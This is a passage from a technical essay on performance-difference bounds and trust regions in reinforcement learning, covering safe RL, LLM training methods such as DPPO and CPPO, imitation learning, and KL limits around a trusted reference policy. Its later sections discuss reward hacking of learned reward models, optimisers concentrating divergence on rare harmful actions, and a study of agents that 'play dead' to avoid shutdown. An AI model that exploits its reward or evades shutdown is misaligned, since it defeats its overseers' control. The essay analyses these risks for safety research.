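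Their update keeps the penalty for the surrogate's error inside the constraint, like the stricter update that Achiam and colleagues abandoned. For runs of $T$ steps the penalty is $2T\varepsilon_c\sqrt{\delta/2}$, with $\varepsilon_c$ now defined for the new charges. At 1,000 steps and a KL limit of 0.01, this is $141\varepsilon_c$, while a probability can't exceed 1. The printed penalty is also too small. The step from total variation to KL divergence is valid for an average over states, but the paper applies it to a sum over all steps of a run, which requires a further factor of $\sqrt{T}$. The experiments also used a cost limit of zero, and the constraint, if applied strictly, would then forbid almost any update. Even so, the practical algorithm reached near-zero cost without giving up reward on all the tasks they describe, with robots ranging from a point mass to a two-legged walker.

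Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation, so individual runs can still violate the constraint. They also say that no algorithm can guarantee safety at every step of training without some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. The machine's missing records of state B are a small example of this problem.

Tangri and Calliess limit the probability of a high total directly. They require the total cost $C$ of a run to reach a threshold $\rho$ with probability at most $p$, a condition known as a value-at-risk constraint. If $C$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $m<\rho$, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality states that

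$$\Pr(C\ge\rho)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\rho-m)^2}.$$

So it is enough to keep $\big(\tfrac1p-1\big)\sigma^2-(\rho-m)^2$ at or below zero. For $p=0.05$, this means keeping the mean $m$ at least 4.36 standard deviations below the threshold $\rho$, compared with 1.64 if the costs followed a normal distribution. The margin is larger because the condition comes from an inequality that holds for every distribution with a finite variance.

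The variance involves the square of the total, which isn't a sum of separate costs for each step. Tangri and Calliess get around this by adding to the state the discounted cost so far, $y_t$, and the current discount. Each step then raises the square by a known amount,

$$y_{t+1}^2-y_t^2=\gamma^{2t}c_t^2+2\gamma^t y_t c_t,$$

and these amounts telescope to $C^2$. CPO's machinery applies again, and with it comes a bound on the worst violation. The numbers are even less favourable than before. With $\gamma=0.99$, a KL limit of 0.01, $p=0.05$ and a worst expected cost advantage of 1, the bound allows the constrained quantity to exceed zero by at least 5.6 million. If each step costs at most 1, that quantity can never be above 47,500. Chebyshev's inequality also fails to apply if the mean is above the threshold, in which case the algorithm falls back on limiting the expected cost until the mean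 is low enough.

On the ice and snow, with a limit of 15 on the 95th percentile of the cost, this was the only algorithm of the four tested that switched entirely to snow. In a second test, a four-legged robot had to run as fast as possible without draining its battery in more than 10% of runs. With a large battery, which let the robot start out safe, the algorithm never drained it in any of five training runs, while CPO and a method that limits the average of the worst outcomes both had failures. This is probably because the mean and variance of the robot's energy use show how close a policy is to the limit long before the battery runs out. The bound can't explain the 
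result. On ice, the variance would be less useful as a warning because it all comes from slips, and an agent that has never slipped would estimate it at zero.

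## Long outputs: language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model solving a maths problem may take 16,000 actions before it receives its only reward. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the end. When the text ends, a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training normally uses no discounting, so the effective horizon is infinite and the earlier bounds, which all contain it, give no guarantee. The length of the text, $T$ tokens, replaces the effective horizon.

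Some of the lemma's premises are easier to meet for text than for robots. If the model uses no outside tools, the text is all it acts on, so the state is complete. Adding a token also changes the text in the same way under every policy.

### The lemma for tokens

The value of an unfinished text is the probability that the old policy would finish it correctly, and a token's advantage is how much that token changes this probability. By the finite-horizon lemma, the change in the success rate is the expected sum of these advantages along texts the new policy writes.

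Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the same change as an average over the old policy's texts. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, let $R$ be the reward for the whole text, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts. Then

$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[R\,(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T-1)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\,\rho_{t+1}\cdots\rho_T\Big].$$

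The first expression reweights each text by how much likelier the new policy is to write it. The second uses a telescoping sum to split the product into one term per token. Dropping the later ratios from each term leaves the surrogate gain,

$$G=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

This equals the sum of the new policy's average advantages, computed on texts written by the old policy. The sum treats each changed token as if the old policy would write the rest of the text.

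Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and correct only if every token is right. The old policy gets each token right with probability 0.999 and the new one with probability 0.9995. The success rate rises from 0.368 to 0.606, a gain of 0.239, while the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.184. If the new policy's probability is 0.998 instead, the success rate falls by 0.233, but the surrogate predicts a fall of 0.368, which would put the success rate slightly below zero.

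The surrogate's error is a sum over positions. Each term is at most twice the new policy's largest average advantage at that position, times the distance between the two policies' distributions over the text before it. Suppose the next-token distributions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in total variation, whatever the text so far. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average advantage is then at most $2\varepsilon$, and by the coupling argument the distributions over the first $t-1$ tokens differ by at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. Adding up the terms gives

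$$|\text{error}|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}4\varepsilon\,(t-1)\,\varepsilon=2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2\le T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence between the next-token distributions after any text. The last step is Pinsker's inequality. With 4,096 tokens and $\delta=0.0001$, the bound is 1,677, but the reward never exceeds 1.

In the 1,000-token example with the better policy, the actual error is 0.055. The total variation form of the bound gives 0.50 and the KL form gives 193. The KL form is much larger because it relies on Pinsker's inequality. The policies differ by 0.0005 per token in total variation, but applying Pinsker's inequality to their KL divergence of 0.00019 only shows that the distance is below 0.0098. That limit is about 20 times the true distance, and the gap widens further because the bound squares the distance.

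### Two versions of the same model

The policy that generated the text and the policy in training usually differ even before the first update. Training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two produce slightly different probabilities from identical weights. The programs may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the total because computers round after each addition. The generating program may also store intermediate results at lower precision.

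Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch worse. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. In a bad case, one program could give a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001.

One remedy is to record which experts the generator chose and replay those choices in training. The training-system paper *Relax* (2026) reports that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reward curve was the same with and without replay, so the extra mismatch did no visible harm in those runs.

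Delay also makes the two policies differ. The system in *Avalon-M1* (2026) starts new texts continuously, so the model may begin a text under one set of weights and finish it several updates later. The system uses one engine and one copy of the weights for both generation and training, computes the final token scores at higher precision, and replays expert choices. These measures reduce the numerical mismatch but not the delay, and the reported run did not constrain the resulting divergence.

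In the lemma, the old policy is the generating program with the weights it had when it produced each token. Many open-source systems instead recompute the old probabilities with the training program and measure the update against those. The ratios then start at exactly 1, which hides the mismatch between the two programs. A similar mismatch arises after training, because the bounds apply to the new policy as the training program computes it, but users receive text from a generating program.

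### Bounds that grow more slowly with length

Trust region masking, a method from December 2025, comes with tighter bounds for long texts. The main improvement relies on KL divergence adding up along a text, to at most $(t-1)\delta$ after $t-1$ tokens. Applying Pinsker's inequality once to this total, instead of separately to each token, bounds the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over the text so far by $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$. Because this bound grows with the square root of the length, the bound on the error grows as $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$.

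Let $K$ be the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole texts, and let $D$ be their total variation distance. If we also know $K$ or $D$, the bound grows even more slowly, in proportion to $T$ when the other quantities stay fixed. This works because the distributions over unfinished texts can't be further apart than those over finished ones.

The table uses 4,096 tokens, $\delta=0.0001$, $\varepsilon=0.005$, $K=0.01$ and $D=0.05$. The last column changes one quantity and keeps the others fixed.

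| Bound on the surrogate's error | Value | What would reduce it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 | $\delta=6\times10^{-8}$ |
| $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | 35 | $\delta=2.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | 8.2 | $\delta=1.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| $4T\varepsilon D$ | 4.1 | $\varepsilon=0.0012$ |

The proposal presents these results as the first non-vacuous guarantees of monotone improvement for long outputs. The best bound is 409 times smaller than the classical one but still four times the largest possible reward. Subtracting ½ from every reward halves all four bounds, because it halves the largest absolute reward without changing the true difference or the surrogate gain. The best bound is then 2.0, which is still vacuous.

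The settings that give the 4.1 bound also imply a much tighter one without the lemma. If a reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over texts. That distance is 0.05 here, so the new policy's average reward can't rise or fall by more than 0.05. The 4.1 bound guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate gain exceeds 4.1.

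Even a bound of 1 would be far too large. If the surrogate predicts a gain of one percentage point, the error must be below 0.01 to guarantee an improvement, which requires a per-token KL divergence of about $3\times10^{-8}$ under the $T^{3/2}$ bound. For a maths model, it is easier to run the new policy on test problems and count correct answers, since wrong answers there harm nobody, whereas a robot arm's mistakes could. With 10,000 independent answers from each version, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

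### Sampled texts and all possible texts

At every token of each sampled text, the masking rule computes the KL divergence between the generator and the model being trained. If the largest value in a text exceeds a threshold, the rule excludes the whole text from the update. A second version uses the average value instead of the largest.

The theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold after every text that could occur, but the rule checks only the texts in the batch. If the mask removes a text, the requirement has failed and the theorem doesn't apply. The requirement can also fail when the mask removes nothing, because the batch may not include the texts where the divergence is too large. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a token where the two versions diverge strongly. A batch of 512 texts has a 95% chance of containing no such text, and the new policy may produce them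 much more often than the old one.

A weaker guarantee avoids this premise by subtracting three terms from the predicted gain: the share of rejected texts, the distance $D$, and an error bound for the accepted texts. The proposal recommends keeping the share of accepted texts above 70%. At 70%, the rejected share alone lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3, where the largest possible gain is 1.

The mask also removes long texts more often than short ones. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, the mask keeps 66% of 4,096-token texts but only 19% of 16,384-token texts. This matters for reasoning models because hard problems often need long solutions.

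In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PPO's clipping made the mismatch between generator and trainer grow and the test score fall. Training stayed stable when masking used a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed when used alone but worked when combined. These results show that masking can stabilise training, but they don't test the guarantee, because at a limit of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens the $T^{3/2}$ bound is about 2,600, even after capping every distance at 1.

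### Which tokens clipping restrains

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping restrains the wrong tokens. Clipping depends on the probability ratio $\rho_t$ of the one token sampled from the old policy. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is half the expected value of $|\rho_t-1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy, so a single ratio gives a very noisy estimate of it.

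The ratio also depends heavily on the token's initial probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks any further increase, although the probability has changed by only 0.0099. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping then has no effect, although the change in probability is about 19 times as large.

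The example is convincing about the relative size of the two changes, but a shift of 0.0099 is small only at a single position. If the same rare token could appear at any of 4,096 positions, the chance of seeing it at least once would rise from 34% to nearly 100%. The classical bound would fall below 1 only if the total variation distance per token were under 0.00017, less than a fiftieth of this shift.

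Qi and colleagues replace clipping with a test of the distance itself, in a method called divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO). An update to a token counts unless it would push the token's ratio further from 1 and the two next-token distributions are already too far apart. Storing the full distributions would take too much memory, so DPPO estimates the distance in one of two ways:

- The binary version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability.
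- The top-K version also tracks the 20 tokens that the generator considers most likely, and groups the rest together.

Both estimates can be too low but never too high, so neither can guarantee that the true distance is small. For example, if the sampled token keeps its probability while two others swap theirs, the binary distance is zero even though the distribution has changed. The top-K estimate is probably close to the true distance, since the 20 likeliest tokens covered 99.4% of the probability at the start of one training run and 99.9% after 100 steps. In practice, the two versions performed about equally well.

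Like clipping, a mask can't guarantee that the policy stays inside the region. All tokens share the same network weights, so updates from other tokens can still change the masked token's probability.

### What the stability tests measured

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. They used low-precision arithmetic to expose numerical problems. Even at a very low learning rate, two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch between generator and trainer grew. DPPO kept the mismatch low and came close to 100% accuracy.

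The choice of old policy also mattered. A method that clipped ratios relative to the recomputed probabilities collapsed, and so did DPPO when the researchers switched it to those probabilities and changed nothing else. This fits the lemma, in which the old policy is the one that produced the data. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training compute.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. They started from a method with no mask and blocked an update only if it lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded answer and that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. The rule blocked at most 0.5% of updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of tokens to which the model assigns high probability can corrupt what it has learned.

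This experiment probably explains more about the collapses than any of the bounds do. The theorems require tiny changes at every token, but training became stable after the researchers blocked a few very large changes.

Five larger comparisons used models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 maths problems. The main baseline was GRPO, a form of PPO that estimates an answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores in all five. On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without expert replay did better than the baselines that used it. GRPO collapsed in one of the five, and so did CISPO, a method that limits the weight of each token's update but doesn't mask any tokens.

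Qi and colleagues also prove two improvement bounds, but neither can explain these results. The first subtracts $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$ from the surrogate gain, as in the classical argument. With the total variation threshold of 0.2 and the limit of 16,384 tokens from the largest runs, the penalty is about 21 million. The second subtracts four times the expected sum of the per-token distances. This penalty is far smaller, but the surrogate gain can never exceed twice that sum, so the bound is never positive and can't certify an improvement for any policy.

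### Restraining early tokens more

A changed token affects everything the model writes after it, so a change near the beginning can do more damage than one near the end. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, account for this in the trust region. Their version of the error bound weights the average distance at token $t$ in proportion to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come.

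Their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO), extends DPPO in two ways. It gives each token a weight $w_t$ that falls in a straight line from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, and it limits the average divergence over the text so far. An update that would push a token's ratio further from 1 counts only if

$$w_tD_t\le\min\{\,d,\ d+b\,W_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\,\},$$

where $D_t$ is the total variation distance at token $t$, $d$ is the limit for a single token and $b$ is the limit on the average. $W_{t-1}$ is the sum of the earlier weights, and $S_{t-1}$ is the weighted sum of the earlier distances. Once the average so far exceeds $b$, the allowance for the next token shrinks.

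For the 30-billion-parameter model, $d$ is 0.2, the same as in Mao and colleagues' comparison run with DPPO. The weights alone therefore limit early tokens no more tightly than DPPO does, and they loosen the limit for later tokens, from 0.2 up to 0.25. The extra restriction comes from the limit on the average. For models without earlier fine-tuning, the method sets $b$ separately for each text, between 0.02 and 0.04 in the largest run.

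The comparison used problems from three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, for the best checkpoint of a run.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust region masking, largest divergence | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
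| Trust region masking, average divergence | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO had the best score on every model. DPPO and CPPO used the same estimate of the distance and the same $d$, so the gap comes from the new constraints. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each constraint alone improved on DPPO. Randomly shuffling the weights across positions lowered the score, so the order of the limits matters, not just the fact that they vary.

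The masking rule that follows its theorem most closely did worst on the largest model. This rule rejects a text if its largest single divergence exceeds a threshold. It tends to reject long answers, which may partly explain the result, because the run with the largest model allowed the longest texts. The threshold came from the original proposal, and another value might have worked better.

These scores can't show monotone improvement. Mao and colleagues selected each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same competition problems, so a run could get worse many times without lowering its entry in the table. Their learning curves provide better evidence of stability.

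CPPO's theoretical guarantee is again too loose to be useful at the settings used in practice. With 16,384 tokens, $d=0.2$, $b=0.02$ and a smallest weight of 0.8, its bound on the surrogate's error is about 2.7 million. That is about an eighth of DPPO's 21 million, but the maximum reward is only 1. Mao and colleagues note that the mask they use in practice relies on an estimate that can be too low, so it doesn't provide the theorem's exact guarantee.

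In all these maths experiments, a program could check the answers. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward model, a network that scores answers according to learned human preferences. DPPO raised the reward from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450. But the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality, so the researchers reported the step-150 checkpoint.

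## Staying near a trusted policy when the reward may be wrong

In the experiment with a learned reward model, training raised the learned reward while scores on a separate test of answer quality fell. A guarantee about the learned reward could not have prevented this, because the learned reward did not accurately measure answer quality.

The performance-difference lemma is useful even when the reward may be wrong, because it holds for every reward function, including one that nobody has written down. If a new policy takes nearly the same actions as a trusted policy, it can't do much worse under any bounded reward function, though how much worse depends on how "nearly the same" is defined.

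### One bound for every reward

Let the trusted policy be the old policy, and suppose the new policy's action distribution is within total variation distance $\alpha$ of it in every state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, but we don't know what they are. In terms of action values, the new policy's average advantage in state $s$ is

$$\bar A(s)=\sum_a\big(\pi^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi^{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

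Action values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. At worst, the new policy moves a share $\alpha$ of its probability from the best action to the worst, which lowers the average by at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. This limit holds in every state, so it doesn't matter where the new policy goes, and the lemma gives

$$\big|V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)\big|\le\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound limits how much performance can change, for better or worse. It requires neither a surrogate gain nor an estimate of the largest advantage, but it can't certify an improvement.

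At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the limit is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. If each update may move the policy by 0.001 from the previous one, the distances can add up, and after ten updates the bound is 100, which is the whole range. The coupling argument gives a slightly tighter limit,

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))},$$

which is 9.1 after one update, 50 after ten and 92 after a hundred. It never quite becomes vacuous, but a policy that might lose half of everything is hardly a safe one. If we instead measure every update against the original trusted policy and keep the total distance below 0.001, the limit stays at 10 however long training continues.

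The bound is tighter if the unknown "reward" is 1 the first time a run enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The total reward in a run is then at most 1, so action values lie between 0 and 1 and the bound has one fewer factor of the effective horizon. With $\alpha=0.001$ and runs that last 100 steps on average, the probability of entering an unsafe state can rise by at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a rise of at most one point, $\alpha$ must be no more than 0.0001.

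### Copying an expert

A learner that imitates an expert never sees a reward, so a guarantee has to hold for rewards the learner doesn't know. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states its results for any per-step cost between 0 and 1, observed or not.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Suppose runs last $T$ steps and the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. When the finite-horizon lemma averages over the expert's states, it uses the learner's advantages, so the reward lost through a mistake depends on what the learner does afterwards. A learner in an unfamiliar state may never recover, so each mistake can reduce the total reward by up to $T$. There are $T\varepsilon$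 mistakes on average, so the learner's expected total reward is at most $T^2\varepsilon$ below the expert's.

With $T=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound is 1,000, the largest cost a run can have, so it rules nothing out even though the learner is right 99.9% of the time. The quadratic growth can actually occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with a formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives 284 at these settings. This happens in a binary sequence where each output copies the last, because one copying error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it.

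The lemma can also be applied with the roles exchanged, so that it averages over the learner's own states and uses the expert's advantages. The loss from a mistake is then the reward that would be lost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If that loss is never more than $u$, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states it visits, the total loss relative to the expert is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=5$, this bound is 5 instead of 1,000.

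The improvement depends on $u$ being small, which means the expert can recover from any single mistake. On the two-state machine, the cautious policy repairs the damage in one step, and $u$ is 1.9. If one wrong action can permanently break the machine, $u$ may be close to $T$, and then the improvement disappears.

It also depends on measuring errors in states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues collect those states with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner first copies recorded expert runs. In each later round, it acts for itself, the expert labels every state it reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies trained along the way has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy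 in the learner's class on all the states collected. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert's corrections, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained learner act, which is a problem on a physical machine.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the same difficulty with a gripper, where a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to observations that no demonstration contains. The survey recommends testing on complete tasks as well as on held-out demonstrations.

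### When it helps to ask the expert

For over a decade, the standard argument for letting learners query the expert was the gap between the bounds $T^2\varepsilon$ and $uT\varepsilon$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this gap came from the analysis.

With $n$ recorded runs and a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, the probability that a run contains any mistake is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$, because the learner has seen whole runs. A policy that makes a mistake somewhere in one run out of twenty will almost certainly contradict at least one of 1,000 recorded runs, however long they are. The older argument uses $\log|\Pi|/n$ to bound only the error rate at a typical step, then unnecessarily multiplies by $T$ to get the number of mistakes per run.

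With a million candidate policies and 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, the probability that a run contains a mistake is about 1.4%, ignoring constants. Such a run loses at most 1,000, so the expected loss is at most about 14. The older argument gives a bound of 13,800. The inequality with $T^2\varepsilon$ still holds, but training on long runs makes $\varepsilon$ much smaller than the value used in the older argument.

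This result assumes a deterministic expert in the learner's policy class and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert can't improve on behaviour cloning in general. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall.

Practitioners nevertheless keep finding that interaction helps, and two 2026 papers offer different reasons. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit to noise in the expert. Suppose the expert takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each of $T$ steps, and we want to match the expert without the noise. If the learner only has recordings, the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. Over 1,000 steps, noise of 0.1% multiplies that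 number by about 2.7, and noise of 1% by more than 20,000. The noisy expert almost never completes a clean run, so the recordings rarely contain the later states of one. A learner that acts for itself can reach those states and ask the expert what to do there. If the noise distribution is known, the number of rounds then grows only with the square of the run length.

They tested this by training models on two tasks. One was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert that was wrong 20% of the time. The other was solving school maths problems, with an expert sampled at a very high temperature, which makes its text more random. Interactive training did much better than behaviour cloning when the experts were noisy, and about as well when they were clean.

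Viano and colleagues' interactive algorithm, OVI, can work with a small learner. Its model must be able to represent the expert's values, but doesn't have to represent the expert's exact choice of actions, which may include arbitrary preferences between equally good options. They also prove that learning with such a model is impossible from recordings alone, since the data needed can grow with the number of states even when runs last two steps and there are only two candidate value functions. In four control tasks, they trained learners with between 2 and 64 neurons per layer to copy an expert with 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger worked well at full size and got worse as the network shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest size.

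However, OVI does not keep the learner's behavior close to the expert's, which is what made imitation attractive for safety. In one test environment, it quickly matched the expert's return while the total variation distance between its runs and the expert's stayed constant. Its guarantee covers only rewards for which its function class contains the expert's value function. If people trusted the expert because of behavior that the reward leaves out, such as never blocking a fire exit, the learner may not copy that behavior.

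### A KL budget around a safe policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a reference model, usually one that already imitates good answers, and train it to maximise a learned reward minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that this penalty mainly limits the damage from errors in the reward, by keeping the policy close to the outputs used to train the reward model. A trust region, by contrast, keeps the advantages accurate during an update, and its centre moves with the policy.

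The bound that holds for every reward shows what such a limit guarantees. Let $K$ again be the KL divergence over whole runs, here of the new policy from the reference. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for each run can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, even if developers don't know what the quantity is. They could deploy a slightly changed policy, monitor it, and let it move further from the reference only once they trust the result. Without monitoring, the allowed changes add up, as they did over the ten updates.

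With a penalty instead of a fixed budget, we know exactly where training leads. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy is the reference reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde R(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $x$ is a whole output and $\tilde R$ the learned reward. A version of the performance-difference lemma in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) says how far any other policy is from this optimum. Its shortfall in the penalised objective is exactly $\beta$ times its expected total KL divergence from $\pi^*$, measured in the states the policy itself visits. Better optimisation therefore brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, whether or not $\pi^*$ is any good.

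*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that if the reference gives two outputs the same probability, which one is more likely under the optimal policy depends only on the learned reward. If $\beta=0.2$ and the reward model rates a bad output 1 point above a good one that is equally likely under the reference, the optimal policy produces the bad output $e^5\approx148$ times as often.

### Spending the budget where it matters

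A random change with a small KL divergence is spread over thousands of decisions, most of them harmless. An optimiser can instead leave nearly every decision unchanged and use all the allowed divergence on the few changes that raise the reward most, so there may be a dangerous policy within a small KL divergence of every safe one.

We can calculate how much such a concentrated change buys. If an event has probability $q$ under the reference and $p$ under the new policy, then

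$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le K.$$

The policy reaches this limit by making the event more likely and keeping the relative probabilities of all other runs the same.

| Budget $K$ | Pinsker limit on any change | Event with $q$ = one in a million | Event with $q$ = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point | up to 0.006% | up to 0.001% |
| 0.02 | 10 points | up to 0.29% | up to 0.10% |
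| 1 | 71 points | up to 9.5% | up to 4.3% |

For rare events, the exact limit is much lower than the bound from Pinsker's inequality. But in the last row, a budget of 1 still lets an optimiser raise an event's probability from one in a million to nearly one in ten. Making the event a million times rarer under the reference only halves the raised probability, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of $q$.

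The bound still holds despite this objection, because it already allows for the worst policy within the limit. The objection applies when developers set a limit too large for the bound to be useful and assume that the policy will deviate only in harmless ways. It also applies when they limit the average distance over visited states, whereas the bound assumes a small distance in *every* state. The machine policy that reaches B by playing fast one time in a hundred, and always pushes there, easily met such an average limit.

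*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, optimisation will concentrate on outputs whose reward the model greatly overestimates. The survey lists the question of when such a reward can be optimised safely among the field's most important open problems.

One reply is to choose the budget from data instead of theory. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use records from a safe policy to calibrate how far an untested policy may depart from it while keeping the risk below a level the user sets. Their guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and any bounded loss, and they tested the method on problems from question answering to the design of biological molecules. Calibrating from data should permit larger changes than a worst-case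 bound would. But someone has to define and measure the loss, so the method doesn't protect against harms nobody thought of.

Another approach is to steer training towards places where the reward is more reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the solution that training finds, and penalises large gradients to favour flat solutions. In language-model experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty. It produced answers that a GPT judge preferred, kept models from focusing on format in maths tasks, and prevented them from exploiting a model that graded their answers. The experiments also found that resetting the reference during training led to flatter regions with a more accurate reward, which is evidence that KL distance is not the only thing that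 matters. However, each reset starts a new KL budget around a policy that has already moved, so the guarantee relative to the original model weakens each time.

### What makes the reference trustworthy

The bound compares the new policy with the trusted policy itself. In practice, the reference policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and trust in a human demonstrator may not carry over to the model.

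Suppose a careful demonstrator would never delete a customer's records. Any policy that might delete them has an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator. An imitator trained on finitely many examples can't rule out deletion, and may give it a probability of one in a million. The policy's divergence from the imitator is then finite, and by the calculation above, a budget of 1 allows deletions in 9.5% of runs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) develops this objection for Bayesian imitators, which average over many possible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour. It summarises the resulting rule as avoiding only what the imitator *knows* the demonstrator would never do.

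The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With suitable settings, a KL limit around this imitator is at least as strict as one around the demonstrator. However, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, and people may have to keep answering requests for help indefinitely.

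The bound also assumes that both policies act in the same environment, but developers usually establish trust in a reference policy through tests, and the policy may not be trustworthy elsewhere. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether an agent that lets people shut it down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. For agents that are close to optimal for a known reward, they show that a small enough change in the environment raises the upper limit on the expected time until shutdown by only one step, unless the new environment contains a state that looks almost exactly like being shut down but allows the agent to leave. The agent can "play dead" in such a state. Adding one can be an arbitrarily small change by their measure of similarity, yet it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one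 that never does.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A patient with diabetes who gets slightly too little insulin at every dose will eventually have dangerously high blood sugar. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) found this pattern in a simulator. The designers' reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

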